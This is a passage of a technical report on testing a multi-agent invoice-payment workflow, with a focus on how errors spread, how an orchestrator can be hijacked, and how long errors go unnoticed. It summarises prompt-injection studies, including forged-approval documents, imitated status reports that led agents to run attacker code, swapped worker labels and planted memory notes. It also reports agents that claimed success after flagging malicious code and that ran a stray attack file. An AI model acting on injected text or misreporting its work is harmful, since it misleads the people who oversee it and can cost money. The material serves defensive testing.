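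One small experiment fits the explanation less well. Huang and colleagues compared two groups of four agents, one in which all the agents exchanged answers and one with a leader and three workers. The fully connected group has more paths, but its arithmetic score dropped by 8 or 12 points, depending on how the errors were introduced, while the led group's dropped by 6 or 8. More connections also give an error more ways to spread. But the arithmetic test has only 50 questions, so the groups differ by only one or two answers.

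Where the fault occurs and whether agents can still reach the evidence therefore explain most of the conflict, though nobody has run the same faults through both sets of systems to confirm it. The label "hierarchical" on a diagram is a poor guide to resilience. Testers learn more by checking, for each decision, whether the agent making it can still get correct information after a particular message goes wrong.

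Neither comparison tested a faulty leader. In their main tests, Huang and colleagues always corrupted an agent that did the work, such as a programmer or a debater. In smaller tests they also corrupted agents that hand out tasks, and the results were worse. MetaGPT's programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Camel's was 29.3 with a fault in the agent that follows instructions and 25.3 with a fault in the agent that gives them.

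They also tested AgentVerse, another of the six systems, on the arithmetic questions with two agents faulty at once. When they inserted errors into messages, the score was 14 with a faulty problem-solver and critic, and 12 with a faulty problem-solver and planner, a difference of one question. When they rewrote the agents' instructions instead, the scores were 14 and 2, a difference of six questions. Both methods gave a lower score when the second faulty agent was the planner rather than the critic, but the numbers are small.

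In the invoice workflow, all information about a payment passes through the orchestrator. If it writes the wrong account number in the payment order, the payment-preparation worker has no other way to get the right one. The company should therefore expect its hierarchy to behave like a single chain when the orchestrator is at fault, even if it behaves differently when a worker is at fault. A tester can check this by repeating the wrong-fact test on two versions of the workflow, the current one and one in which the payment-preparation worker can look up confirmed bank details itself.

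### Failures without a warning

A workflow that stops when something is wrong may be inconvenient, but it limits exposure. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if work continued past the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, and the task then failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, and the rate depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
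|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered | 2.3% |
| Final evidence late or never delivered | 0% |

When a message fails to arrive, the next agent usually has nothing to work on and the software reports a problem. But a message with a missing part can still be readable. In the invoice workflow, a payment order without its credit note looks like an ordinary payment order, so the partial-content test deserves high priority.

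The overall figure of 20.7% depends on the experiment's mix of faults, so a company with a different mix would get a different figure. The 76.2% also needs careful interpretation, because the scoring required correct evidence as well as a correct answer. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the run counted as a silent failure even though the workflow gave the right answer. An auditor might agree, since a correct payment without the clerk's confirmation breaks the company's rules. But no money would be missing, so the company should count such cases separately from financial losses.

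These rates exclude about a third of the failures, which had incomplete records. The definition also covers only what happens at the time of the fault, not how long a person or a later check would take to discover the error.

Backup paths mainly remove noisy failures. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues could compare directly, the flat workflow failed 32.1% of the time and the sequential one 94.6%. But silent failures occurred in 16.6% of all flat runs and 17.6% of all sequential ones, and they made up about half of the flat workflow's failures. A company that adds a backup path may therefore see far fewer failures overall but still have nearly as many silent ones.

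### Predicting how far an error spreads

A workflow with many agents has more combinations of faults than anyone can test. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each agent separately and calculating the effect on the whole workflow, using a model called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

The method starts with pairs of runs, one ordinary and one with an inserted error. At each agent, another language model scores how much the two inputs differ and how much the two outputs differ, from 0 (no difference) to 1. If an agent acts several times, each turn counts as a separate step, so a workflow that goes back and forth becomes a sequence without loops.

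REPA then estimates two quantities for each step. One, written A, describes how strongly differences in earlier messages change what the agent reads. The other, M, describes how strongly a change in what the agent reads alters what it writes:

input difference = A × differences in earlier messages

output difference = M × input difference

The values come from a statistical fit to one set of questions. For a new question, the model calculates the rest using only the size of the original error and the order of the steps.

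This example uses three steps in the invoice workflow, with invented values. The orchestrator makes a plan, the supplier-records worker checks the account, and the orchestrator then writes the payment order from its plan and the worker's report. An error changes the orchestrator's first input by 0.5.

| Step | Input difference | M | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's plan | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
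| Worker's check | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Payment order | 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.297 |

The error reaches the payment order by two routes. The route straight from the plan contributes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.216, and the route through the worker contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.081, for a total of 0.297. If the worker removed the error completely from its report, the total would fall only to 0.216. Halving the orchestrator's response when it makes the plan would halve the total, because both routes start with the plan.

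The full model does this for four types of error at once: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. A and M become tables of numbers, which lets the model represent, for example, a factual error in one message leading to invented content in the next. The result measures how much the output changes, so a difference of 0.297 does not mean a 30% chance of a wrong payment.

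Yu and colleagues checked the predictions on new questions in six workflows with three sizes of Qwen, a family of openly available models. The predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, matched the measured order well, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). A simpler method that ignored the steps in between scored 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was much less accurate at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. A company could use such predictions to decide which faults to test first, but not to estimate its losses.

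The same study comes closest to simulating a faulty orchestrator. It inserted factual errors either into the input shared by several agents or into a single agent's input. Averaged over the six workflows, errors in the shared input reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Errors in a single agent's input reduced it by about 2 to 4 points.

When an orchestrator misunderstands a task, it passes the same error to every worker, and none of them has a correct version of the task that would reveal it.

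The experiment still differs from a mistake by an orchestrator in several ways. The error was in the material supplied to the agents, not in a plan that one of them wrote. An orchestrator can send different instructions to different workers, and it can revise its plan when their reports conflict. Workers in a business may also have independent sources, such as the supplier database, whereas these agents answered questions from the text they received. Such sources could make a real mistake less damaging than the figures suggest. But an orchestrator that also combines the results can repeat its error after the workers have corrected it. To test an orchestrator's mistake directly, the researchers would have to corrupt only its instructions and leave the source material intact.

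### From benchmarks to the accounts department

The agents in these experiments mostly solved programming exercises, answered questions or used simulated websites. Results varied so much between tasks that a company cannot assume any of the rates apply to its own workflow. In the flat workflow that Zhou and colleagues tested, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and all the software repairs to fail.

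The models tested are another reason for caution. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Yu and colleagues used fairly small models that often failed even without an inserted error. In one of their workflows, the oldest of the three models answered only 38% of questions correctly with no error inserted. GPT-5, the stronger of the two models that Jia and colleagues tested, dates from 2025. Newer models may catch more mistakes, but the blind trust result is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

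Language models also did much of the judging. Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 classify how the agents reacted, and its labels agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample. The evidence for REPA's scores is weaker, because the researchers compared the model that produced them with two other models, not with people. In the experiments behind the predictions, that model also received information about the inserted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. For the invoice workflow, the tester can avoid most of this problem by checking whether the payment order contains the right account number.

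The errors were artificial. Researchers or their software chose what to alter, when and how often, so the experiments show what happens after an error but not how often orchestrators make one. Real mistakes may also cluster, for example on busy afternoons or among suppliers with similar names. The invoice company can make its tests more realistic by inserting the orchestrator's actual mistakes, taken from its logs. Those will include only the mistakes somebody has noticed, so the company will still need invented ones to cover the rest.

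## Simulating a hijacked orchestrator

A hijacking, unlike an accidental error, involves an attacker who can keep trying until something works. The invoice company therefore needs one test of how easily an outsider could take control of the orchestrator, and another of how much harm that outsider could then do.

In a hijack-rate test, the tester sends hostile material to the working orchestrator and counts how often it pursues the attacker's aim. An assumed-hijack test assumes the attack has already succeeded. The tester makes a closed copy of the workflow that uses dummy money and replaces the orchestrator's decisions with a script. The script gives orders that would be harmful in the real workflow, such as paying an unconfirmed account, and the tester records which ones the workers, tools and people let through.

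The hijack-rate test measures how often one set of attacks succeeds against one version of the system. The assumed-hijack test lists what the rest of the system would allow after a hijacking, but doesn't estimate how likely a hijacking is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports examining both who can influence the agent and what the agent is authorised to do, because filtering hostile text treats only the symptom if the agent's authority isn't limited, and limits on authority alone address only part of the cause.

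### Why a clean result is not enough

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on one system. A supervisor, written as ordinary code, passed each task to a researcher that retrieved documents, a validator that approved or rejected the proposed action, and an executor that carried it out on a test database of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were requests for something unsafe.

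The first attack was a retrieved document that falsely claimed the action already had approval. None of the unsafe actions went through, even when the validator's own judgement was the only protection. The researchers then replaced the validator with a program that approved everything, and every unsafe action went through. Testing only the first attack would have missed this failure. When the researchers added a separate permission check in front of the database, no unsafe actions went through, even though the validator was still compromised.

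The permission check combined a signed token, which showed that the approval came from the validator and applied to that task, with a fixed policy listing which actions were allowed on which data. When the compromised program held the signing key, the policy alone stopped all of its attacks, but the token alone stopped none. The invoice company would face the same problem, because a hijacked orchestrator would send its orders with its own genuine credentials.

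The experiment tested a validator, not an orchestrator, and used only one model. The same researchers wrote the tasks and the policies, so the result shows that the software enforced a correct policy, not that companies usually write correct ones. The forged approval was also so conspicuous that it led the validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks as well. An agent can have a low hijack rate because it refuses too much, so a tester should mix legitimate invoices with the hostile ones and count how many of the legitimate ones get paid.

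### Running the assumed-hijack test

The tester writes at least one harmful order for each kind of action on the company's map and inserts each one in place of the orchestrator model's answer. The rest of the workflow then runs as usual. These results are invented.

| Scripted order | What happens in the copy | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $4,900 to an account that no clerk has confirmed | The payment tool accepts it | Nothing |
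| Pay $5,001 to the same account | The tool waits for a person | The approver, if the screen shows that the account is new |
| Change a dummy supplier's bank details, then pay its next invoice | The database accepts the change under the shared login | Nothing |
| Make 700 payments of $5,000 in an hour | The tool accepts 600 of them, worth $3 million | The limit on calls, for the last 100 |
| Email a decoy price list to an outside address | The copy's mail server accepts it | Nothing |
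| Save a note that a clerk has confirmed a new account | The note appears in the next session | Nothing |

One way to simulate the hijacking is to add malicious instructions to one agent's system prompt and leave the other agents unchanged. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, does this. The method is easy to use, but the model may not follow the instructions. When Huang and colleagues told agents to make errors, the agents made far fewer than requested.

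If a test relies on a real model to make the harmful request, many runs can end without testing anything beyond the model. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public competition in which people had tried to make a bank's payment agent send money where it should not. The bank was simulated, and 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took turns as the agent. At the strictest of five levels, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its instructions told it to call the transfer tool anyway because a guard would intercept the call. With no guard in place, only 5,640 of 22,320 runs contained a request to pay. The other three quarters tested nothing beyond the model, whereas a script would have made the request every time.

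With the guard in place, the models made 9,385 transfer calls at that level, and the guard refused them all. Those calls came from 4,960 runs, so models often tried again after a refusal. A good script should also retry, by repeating the order, splitting it into smaller amounts or sending it through a different worker.

At the three levels where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the guard and in none of 69,297 with it. Payments to permitted recipients still went through in 25,370 of the guarded runs, so the guard was not simply blocking everything. Uchibeke works for the company behind the guard, so an independent replication would be useful.

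The guard checked whether a recipient was on a list and whether the payment was within limits such as the maximum amount. It could not check whether a payment to a listed recipient was justified. The invoice company's list of accounts is in the supplier database, which the supplier-records worker can edit, so the most important order in the table is the one that changes an account and then pays it. A tester who tried only direct payments to unlisted accounts could add a guard, see it stop them all and miss this problem.

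The tester should log separately whether the orchestrator gave the order, the worker passed it on, the tool accepted it, the money moved and anyone received an alert, because a worker that refuses once may comply on the next run. A stricter test also replaces the workers with scripts, which fits the earlier conclusion that all five agents count as one party.

The results depend on how closely the copy matches the real workflow. If the bank has fraud checks that the copy lacks, the test overstates the exposure. The script also tries only the orders the tester thought of.

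### Six routes into the orchestrator

The hijack-rate test needs hostile material from every source the orchestrator reads. A tester who tries only hostile emails learns little about how the orchestrator would respond to a false note in the memory store.

| Source | Example in the invoice workflow | How to isolate it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Someone who can send the orchestrator instructions but has no authority over payments | Use an account with few permissions |
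| Document | An invoice attachment | Mix altered invoices with ordinary ones |
| Tool result | A supplier record or a tool's description | Alter the returned text and leave the tool alone |
| Worker's reply | The email reader's report | Script the reply |
| Stored memory | A note about a supplier | Plant the note in one session and test in a later one |
| Claimed identity of a worker | The name or model shown for each worker | Swap the labels and leave the workers unchanged |

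A system that blocks one route of attack may still be open to another. In the test system built by Naik and colleagues, the database agent cannot retrieve private data for a user who lacks permission, so that user gains nothing by persuading the orchestrator directly. But the attacker can still plant text in data that one of the workers reads.

The tester also needs an unmistakable sign that an attack succeeded. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses planted markers. In one of its tests, the tester tries to make an agent fetch a page that contains a unique token, and counts the attack as successful only if the token appears in the agent's reply. The invoice company could similarly give each hostile email its own dummy account number, so that a payment order with that number would show which email worked.

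Asking a language model to judge the transcripts is less reliable than checking the record of executed transfers. When Uchibeke compared two judge models with that record, one had found 99.1% of the forbidden transfers and the other only 64.4%.

### Different attacks, different rates

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) gave an early demonstration that an outsider could take over the coordination of a multi-agent system. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from 2024. Their attack imitated the status reports that agents use to coordinate, so the orchestrator treated the attacker's text as a trusted worker's progress update.

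A hostile web page led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the system and averaged across models. These averages don't match the paper's results for each model, whose simple means range from 48.5% to 76.5%. Both ranges are far higher than the 0% to 1% success rates of three earlier types of injection text on the systems where the researchers tried them.

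The models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The contrast is still useful, because a team that had tested only the older texts would have reported a rate near zero.

A worker's refusal did not always protect the system. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. This is another reason to test what happens after the orchestrator gives a bad order.

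Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attack routes within a single system that had an orchestrator and five workers that analysed financial documents. They ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts for each. They counted an attack as successful when an agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Route | Types of attack | Success rate with instructions as the only defence | Success rate with four added defences |
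|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs, including documents | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Documents were the most successful type, at 48%. This supports testing invoices and attachments first, since they are the easiest things for a stranger to send.

The figures are probably somewhat high for these models, because Paul and Nandy report the highest of the three models' rates for each type of attack. If each model had a true rate of 30% and was tested 50 times, the highest of the three measured rates would average about 35% by chance. The researchers also rewrote texts that failed in early rounds, so the rates are for improved attacks.

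The 31% rate for messages between agents seems to apply to the second step of a longer attack, because most descriptions of these attacks start with an agent that is already compromised. Suppose a document compromises a worker 48% of the time, and the worker's poisoned reply then misleads the next agent 36% of the time, which is the paper's rate for that type of attack. If the steps are independent, both succeed in about 17% of attempts.

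The paper reports that all four defences together reduce the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but its rates by route average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the defences helped against these particular texts.

Having every agent sign its messages, one of the defences, reduced the rate between agents from 31% to 2.8% on its own. A signature can stop an outsider from posing as the email reader, but it probably won't stop a genuine email reader that has been misled by a hostile email, because that agent signs its own report. Safin and colleagues found this gap when their compromised validator held the key. The invoice company should therefore run the worker's-reply test with properly signed messages.

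### Trusting a worker by its label

An orchestrator often sees a description of each worker before it sees any work. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied whether these descriptions affect which workers it trusts. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios, such as a harmful add-on, a hostile web page or a false entry in memory. In each task, the orchestrator had four workers and could change files only through them. One worker received a private goal that made it careless, malicious or eager for control, while the other three served the user.

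The labels showed a worker's model, its tier (top-end or cheaper) or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. The researchers could hide the labels, show them truthfully or swap them. They tested 16 systems, each pairing one of eight models with one of three harnesses. Of the 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid.

The main finding is that the orchestrator still followed the risky worker in 72.0% of runs in which another worker's evidence contradicted that worker, averaged across the 16 systems, with a range from 48% to 100%. Most runs had no such contradiction, so this is not a general hijack rate. The paper's tally of failure types lists 760 valid runs, or 2.7%, in which the risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction. The risky worker's response determined what the system did in 19.7% to 22.2% of tasks, depending on the harness, which is closer to a hijack rate.

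Labels had a large effect on which workers the orchestrator consulted. It obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on actions, raising the share of tasks in which that response governed execution from 18.1% to 25.3%. Some of the difference may not come from the labels, because the set of workers also changed in the three example comparisons that the paper details. A cleaner test would change only the label, as in the table of routes.

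When the orchestrator had to consult all four workers, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks that contained any, down from 63.8% when it could choose how many to consult. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only about five percentage points.

The timing of the orchestrator's correction mattered more. In runs where all four workers replied and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. A second opinion is therefore most useful to the invoice company before the payment order goes out.

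Mao and colleagues also tried three defences on one model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but slightly worsened the score for harm at the end of a run in two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine worsened that score in all three, by between 0.2 and 6.5 points out of 100. Like a signature, this proof shows who a worker is but not whether its advice is sound. Requiring a check before each change had mixed results.

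A language model scored the runs. On a sample of 96 runs, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky worker had kept control despite contrary evidence. That is good enough for broad comparisons, but small differences between systems could be due to scoring errors.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a hostile email hijacks the orchestrator in 2% of attempts. Each attempt then has a 98% chance of failing, so in a test of 50 independent attempts, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that all 50 fail and the test misses the vulnerability.

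| True success rate | Chance of finding nothing in 50 attempts | In 150 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 86% | 74% |

The same formula gives an upper limit after a test with no successes. The tester looks for the rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

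With 95% confidence, the limit is about 1% for 300 attempts and 5.8% for 50. The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three.

The calculation requires independent attempts, and many tests that look large lack them. If the tester writes 10 emails and runs each 30 times, the 300 runs mostly measure the effect of those 10 emails. Treating each email as one attempt gives an upper limit of 26%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs are counted separately.

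Uchibeke handles this problem well. None of the 69,297 guarded runs produced a forbidden payment, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such payments at 0.0043% if the runs were independent. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions in the original competition, and attempts from one session tend to resemble each other. Using sessions as the unit raises the limit to 0.38%, almost 90 times as high. This adjustment is necessary because a single session can account for many successes, as one did for 67 of the 140 without the guard.

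The clean result of the document attack by Safin and colleagues is even weaker evidence. They ran each of the 24 unsafe tasks three times. If we count each task once, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, even for that one kind of document.

### An attacker who adapts

The 36% and 1% figures apply to future attacks only if those attacks are like a random sample from the same pool as the test attacks, but a real attacker chooses what to send and learns from what fails.

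An attacker can overcome a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each email has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The company handles 400 invoices a day, so 300 extra emails over a few weeks might not attract attention. A report that the rate is "below 1%" should therefore also state how many attempts a stranger could make before someone blocked them.

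An attacker can also change methods, and then the old rate no longer applies. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, a new kind of attack on the same systems raised the rate from about 1% to more than 45%. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their fixed texts may understate what an adaptive attacker could do, and cite a review that found success rates above 85% against leading defences.

Replaying old attacks on a new model has a similar weakness. Of the 2,809 competition attacks at the three levels with restricted recipients, 73 caused a forbidden payment on at least one of the 14 models when Uchibeke replayed the whole conversation. None succeeded on more than five models, and five models made no forbidden payments. Switching models would probably stop a known attack, but it would give little assurance about new ones, because the competitors wrote their attacks for the competition's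 agent and had no chance to adjust them to the other models.

A company can partly account for attackers who adapt by giving a small red team a fixed period, say a week, to read the orchestrator's replies and revise its attacks. The useful result is how far the team got and how much effort it needed. If the team fails, the company can't use that one result to calculate how often attackers in general would succeed. The assumed-hijack test avoids this problem because its results don't depend on how the attacker got in.

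### Keeping the test contained

Both tests deliberately make a system with tool access misbehave. Several AI tests reached real outside systems in 2026, so the set-up needs as much care as the test itself.

As in the error tests, the copy should contain only dummy accounts and invented suppliers. Real supplier addresses in a copied database are dangerous even if the payment tool is a dummy, because the email reader could email them. The test should also replace the harmful step with a harmless one. For example, Triedman and colleagues altered the agent that runs code so that it wrote a unique string to a file and stopped instead of running the attack.

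The copy should contain no live credentials, including in its settings, logs and memory stores, because a password removed from the payment tool may still be in an old log. The tester creates new logins and confirms before the first run that the real systems do not recognise them.

The copy must not be able to reach the outside world, except for the model provider if the model runs elsewhere. Mao and colleagues started each run in a fresh environment, used local imitations of outside services and allowed connections only to listed model providers. After blocking other connections, the tester should check the block by trying to contact a harmless server the company controls from inside the copy, by web and by email. The server's log should show no contact. It makes sense to repeat this check after every change to the set-up, since a new tool can bring its own connection.

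Testers also need to keep hostile material out of the agents' reach until the test that uses it. In one run by Triedman and colleagues, the agents' only task was to describe a harmless file. After finishing, they explored the folder, found an attack file for another test and executed it.

Finally, a named person should watch the test and be able to stop it with a control that the orchestrator cannot change. The control should stop the workers as well as the orchestrator, because they may still be carrying out its earlier orders. Before the test, this person should try the control during an ordinary run and time how long the last payment order takes to stop.

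## Estimating how long an error would go unnoticed

A stop control can limit the damage only once somebody knows to use it. In the invoice workflow, the orchestrator could send money to the wrong accounts for minutes or weeks before anyone notices. A new workflow has no history of such delays, but the company can estimate them from how often people check payments, what they see when they check, and how fast they can act.

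### From the wrong payment to the last correction

The delay consists of several stages, each with its own cause and its own record.

| Stage | What sets its length | Record that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| From the first wrong act to the first signal | Whether the error shows anywhere outside the orchestrator's own text | The orchestrator's trace for the start; the payment log, an alert or a supplier's call for the signal |
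| Until someone looks | How often people check, and who receives the alerts | The time when the clerk opened the payment or took the call |
| Until someone recognises the orchestrator's error | What the person can compare the payment with | The first note that describes the payment as wrong, and the first that names the orchestrator |
| Until the orchestrator stops | Who has the authority and the access | The last call that the payment tool accepted |
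| Until the company has reversed the effects | Banks, recipients and the number of altered records | Returned money, restored bank details, deleted notes |

The company usually works out when an error began by going back through the traces after discovering it. If the company deletes traces after ten days and the error is three weeks old, nobody can find when it began, and the delay in noticing it looks shorter than it was.

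The record should show both when someone noticed the error and when someone traced it to the orchestrator. A clerk who finds a payment to the wrong account may correct it and blame a typing mistake. Detection time ends at that point, but the orchestrator keeps making the same error until someone connects the payment to the orchestrator.

People can also see a clear warning and still miss the problem. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) records a staged attack on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A worker agent warned that a script it had received would connect to an outside server, and asked whether to go ahead. The orchestrator passed the question to the user, who said yes, and the script uploaded a settings file.

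### The sampling formula

The company's main chance of finding an error is the clerk who rechecks a random 5% of payments. Suppose the orchestrator has begun to confuse suppliers with similar names, so that a share f of payments goes to the wrong account. The clerk checks a share s of all payments and recognises a wrong one with probability d. A payment reveals the error only if it is wrong, falls into the sample and looks wrong to the clerk. If these are independent, the chance for each payment is

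p = f · s · d

The wait for the first discovery works like the wait for a six when rolling a die. The chance is 1/6 per roll, so it takes six rolls on average. The first discovery therefore takes an average of

1/p = 1/(f · s · d) payments

A share f of those payments is wrong, so the number of wrong payments by then is

f × 1/(f · s · d) = 1/(s · d)

The share f cancels out. With f = 2%, s = 5% and d = 80%, p is 0.0008, so discovery takes 1,250 invoices on average, or 3.1 working days at 400 invoices a day. By then the orchestrator has made 25 bad payments, worth $50,000.

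| Share of payments that are wrong | Invoices until discovery | Time until discovery | Bad payments | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | half an hour | 25 | $50,000 |
| 2% | 1,250 | 3.1 working days | 25 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 62.5 working days | 25 | $50,000 |

A rare error lasts longer but does no more damage before the clerk finds it. To reduce the damage, the company has to raise s or d. Doubling the sample to 10% would halve the expected loss.

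The top row is based on the clerk rechecking payments as they go out. If the clerk rechecks them at the end of the day instead, an orchestrator that misdirects every payment will already have sent $800,000. In the bottom row, the account reconciliation every 20 working days would normally find the error first, after about four bad payments.

Some waits are much longer than the average. By the rule of three, which also applied to the hijack tests, the error goes unnoticed for more than roughly 3/p payments one time in 20. Here that is about 3,740 invoices, or 9.4 working days, and a loss of about $150,000. If the clerk dismisses the first bad payment as a slip and suspects the orchestrator only after finding another, the average delay doubles to 6.25 days and the average loss to $100,000.

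The value of d needs the most care. A clerk who catches 80% of errors on average may catch four in five of every kind, or may catch every wrong account and never notice a missing credit note. In the second case, d is zero for missing credit notes and the formula gives no finite answer.

### When the clerk sees only a summary

Suppose the clerk's screen shows only the orchestrator's own summary of each payment, such as "matched, account confirmed". If the orchestrator has confused two suppliers, its summary contains the same mistake, and the clerk has nothing to compare it with. Then d = 0 for this error, and the clerk would miss it even after rechecking every payment.

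The next chance to catch the error is the reconciliation, which takes place every 20 working days. An error that starts at a random point in that cycle goes unnoticed for an average of 10 working days. At eight bad payments a day, the loss is 80 payments, or $160,000, and twice that if the error starts just after a reconciliation. This assumes that the reconciliation catches the error the first time and that no supplier complains earlier. The change of screen has more than tripled the expected loss, although the orchestrator makes the same mistakes.

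When the clerk's check works, adding the reconciliation only slightly reduces the average time to find the error, from 3.1 days to about 2.6.

The 80% is an assumption, and studies of people who oversee agents suggest that a company should measure d before relying on a high value. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Many missed the silent defects but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the defects, and others misread evidence of them.

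A better display may not be enough to make people more accurate at finding an agent's errors. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read through a list of an agent's steps. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only how quickly people found the errors they caught would have counted the new display as a clear improvement.

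Neither study tested payment clerks, who may do better because a supplier's record gives them one right answer to compare against. However, the record has to come directly from the database, not through the orchestrator.

Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, is more pessimistic in Security Management's *The Authority Gap*. He argues that people cannot audit reasoning at machine speed and end up as rubber stamps, partly because of automation bias, the habit of trusting automated output over one's own judgement. He offers no data. The clerk with the summary screen is certainly a rubber stamp, but not because of the agents' speed. A reviewer who checks 5% of payments doesn't have to keep up with the agents, as long as they can recognise a bad payment.

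### Planting errors to measure the delay

The company can replace its assumed values with measured ones by planting harmless errors (seeded errors) that the organiser of the exercise knows about but the clerks do not.

To measure d alone, the organiser adds known bad payments to the clerk's sample and counts how many the clerk reports. If the clerk finds 16 of 20, the estimate of d is 80%, but with only 20 test payments the true value could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

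Measuring the whole delay takes more work. The seeded error should be one that continues, as the orchestrator's own errors would, because a single bad payment has only a 5% chance of reaching the clerk. For example, the organiser can add eight invoices a day from invented suppliers, about 2% of the normal flow, and alter the orchestrator's payment orders so that the money goes to the wrong account, which the company also owns, so it loses nothing.

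An internal auditor is a good choice to run the exercise, because the people under test should not run it themselves. The auditor keeps a sealed list of the seeds with their starting times and warns the bank and one senior manager. The clerks know that such exercises take place but not when. For each seed, the auditor records when somebody looked, when somebody recognised the error and when somebody could have stopped the payments. After ten working days, the auditor withdraws any seed that nobody has found. The seeds should be of different kinds, such as wrong accounts, missing credit notes and duplicate payments.

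Tidwell recommends a related trap, which he calls canary data. Defence companies would plant fake design documents that no legitimate task requires, and any agent that opened one would set off a silent alarm. The invoice company could do the same with a dummy supplier record. This might expose a hijacked orchestrator searching for things to steal, but it would not catch an honest mix-up between two real suppliers. The trap also gives no information about the clerks.

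### The errors that nobody found

Suppose the company plants ten errors, one at a time. The clerks find six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 working days, and still haven't found the other four when the ten days run out.

The average for the six is 2.8 days, slightly shorter than the formula's 3.1, but it leaves out the four longest waits. Statisticians call these unfinished waits censored because only their minimum length is known, which here is ten days each.

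| Treatment of the four unfound errors | Average delay | Loss at eight bad payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.8 days | $45,000 |
| Pretend that someone found them on day 10 | 5.7 days, a minimum | $91,000 |
| Assume the same chance of discovery every day | 9.5 days | $152,000 |

The last row divides the total waiting time by the number of discoveries. The six errors that were found went unnoticed for 17 days in total and the other four for 40, which gives an average of 57/6 = 9.5 days per discovery. Putting 9.5 days, or 3,800 invoices, into the sampling formula gives d = 1/(3,800 × 0.02 × 0.05), or about 26%, far below the assumed 80%.

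The 9.5-day estimate assumes that each error has the same chance of being found every day. If all four unfound errors were missing credit notes, and the clerk's screen doesn't show credit notes, they might have stayed hidden for good. The estimate would then be too long for the other errors and far too short for these. The auditor can avoid the assumption by reporting that the clerks had found half the seeded errors by day 4 and that 40% remained hidden on day 10. But the test used only ten errors, so the true share found within ten days could be anything from 26% to 88%.

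Logs of ordinary work have a similar gap. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced corrections in three experiments by a team of AI agents and a human. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own. These figures are encouraging about a lead agent's ability to correct itself, but they cover only errors that somebody corrected, and the log can't show how many remained.

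### Talking through the response

Seeded errors mainly test whether somebody notices, while a tabletop exercise tests what people would do next. Without touching the real system, the clerks, managers and administrators who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one together as a facilitator reveals one fact at a time.

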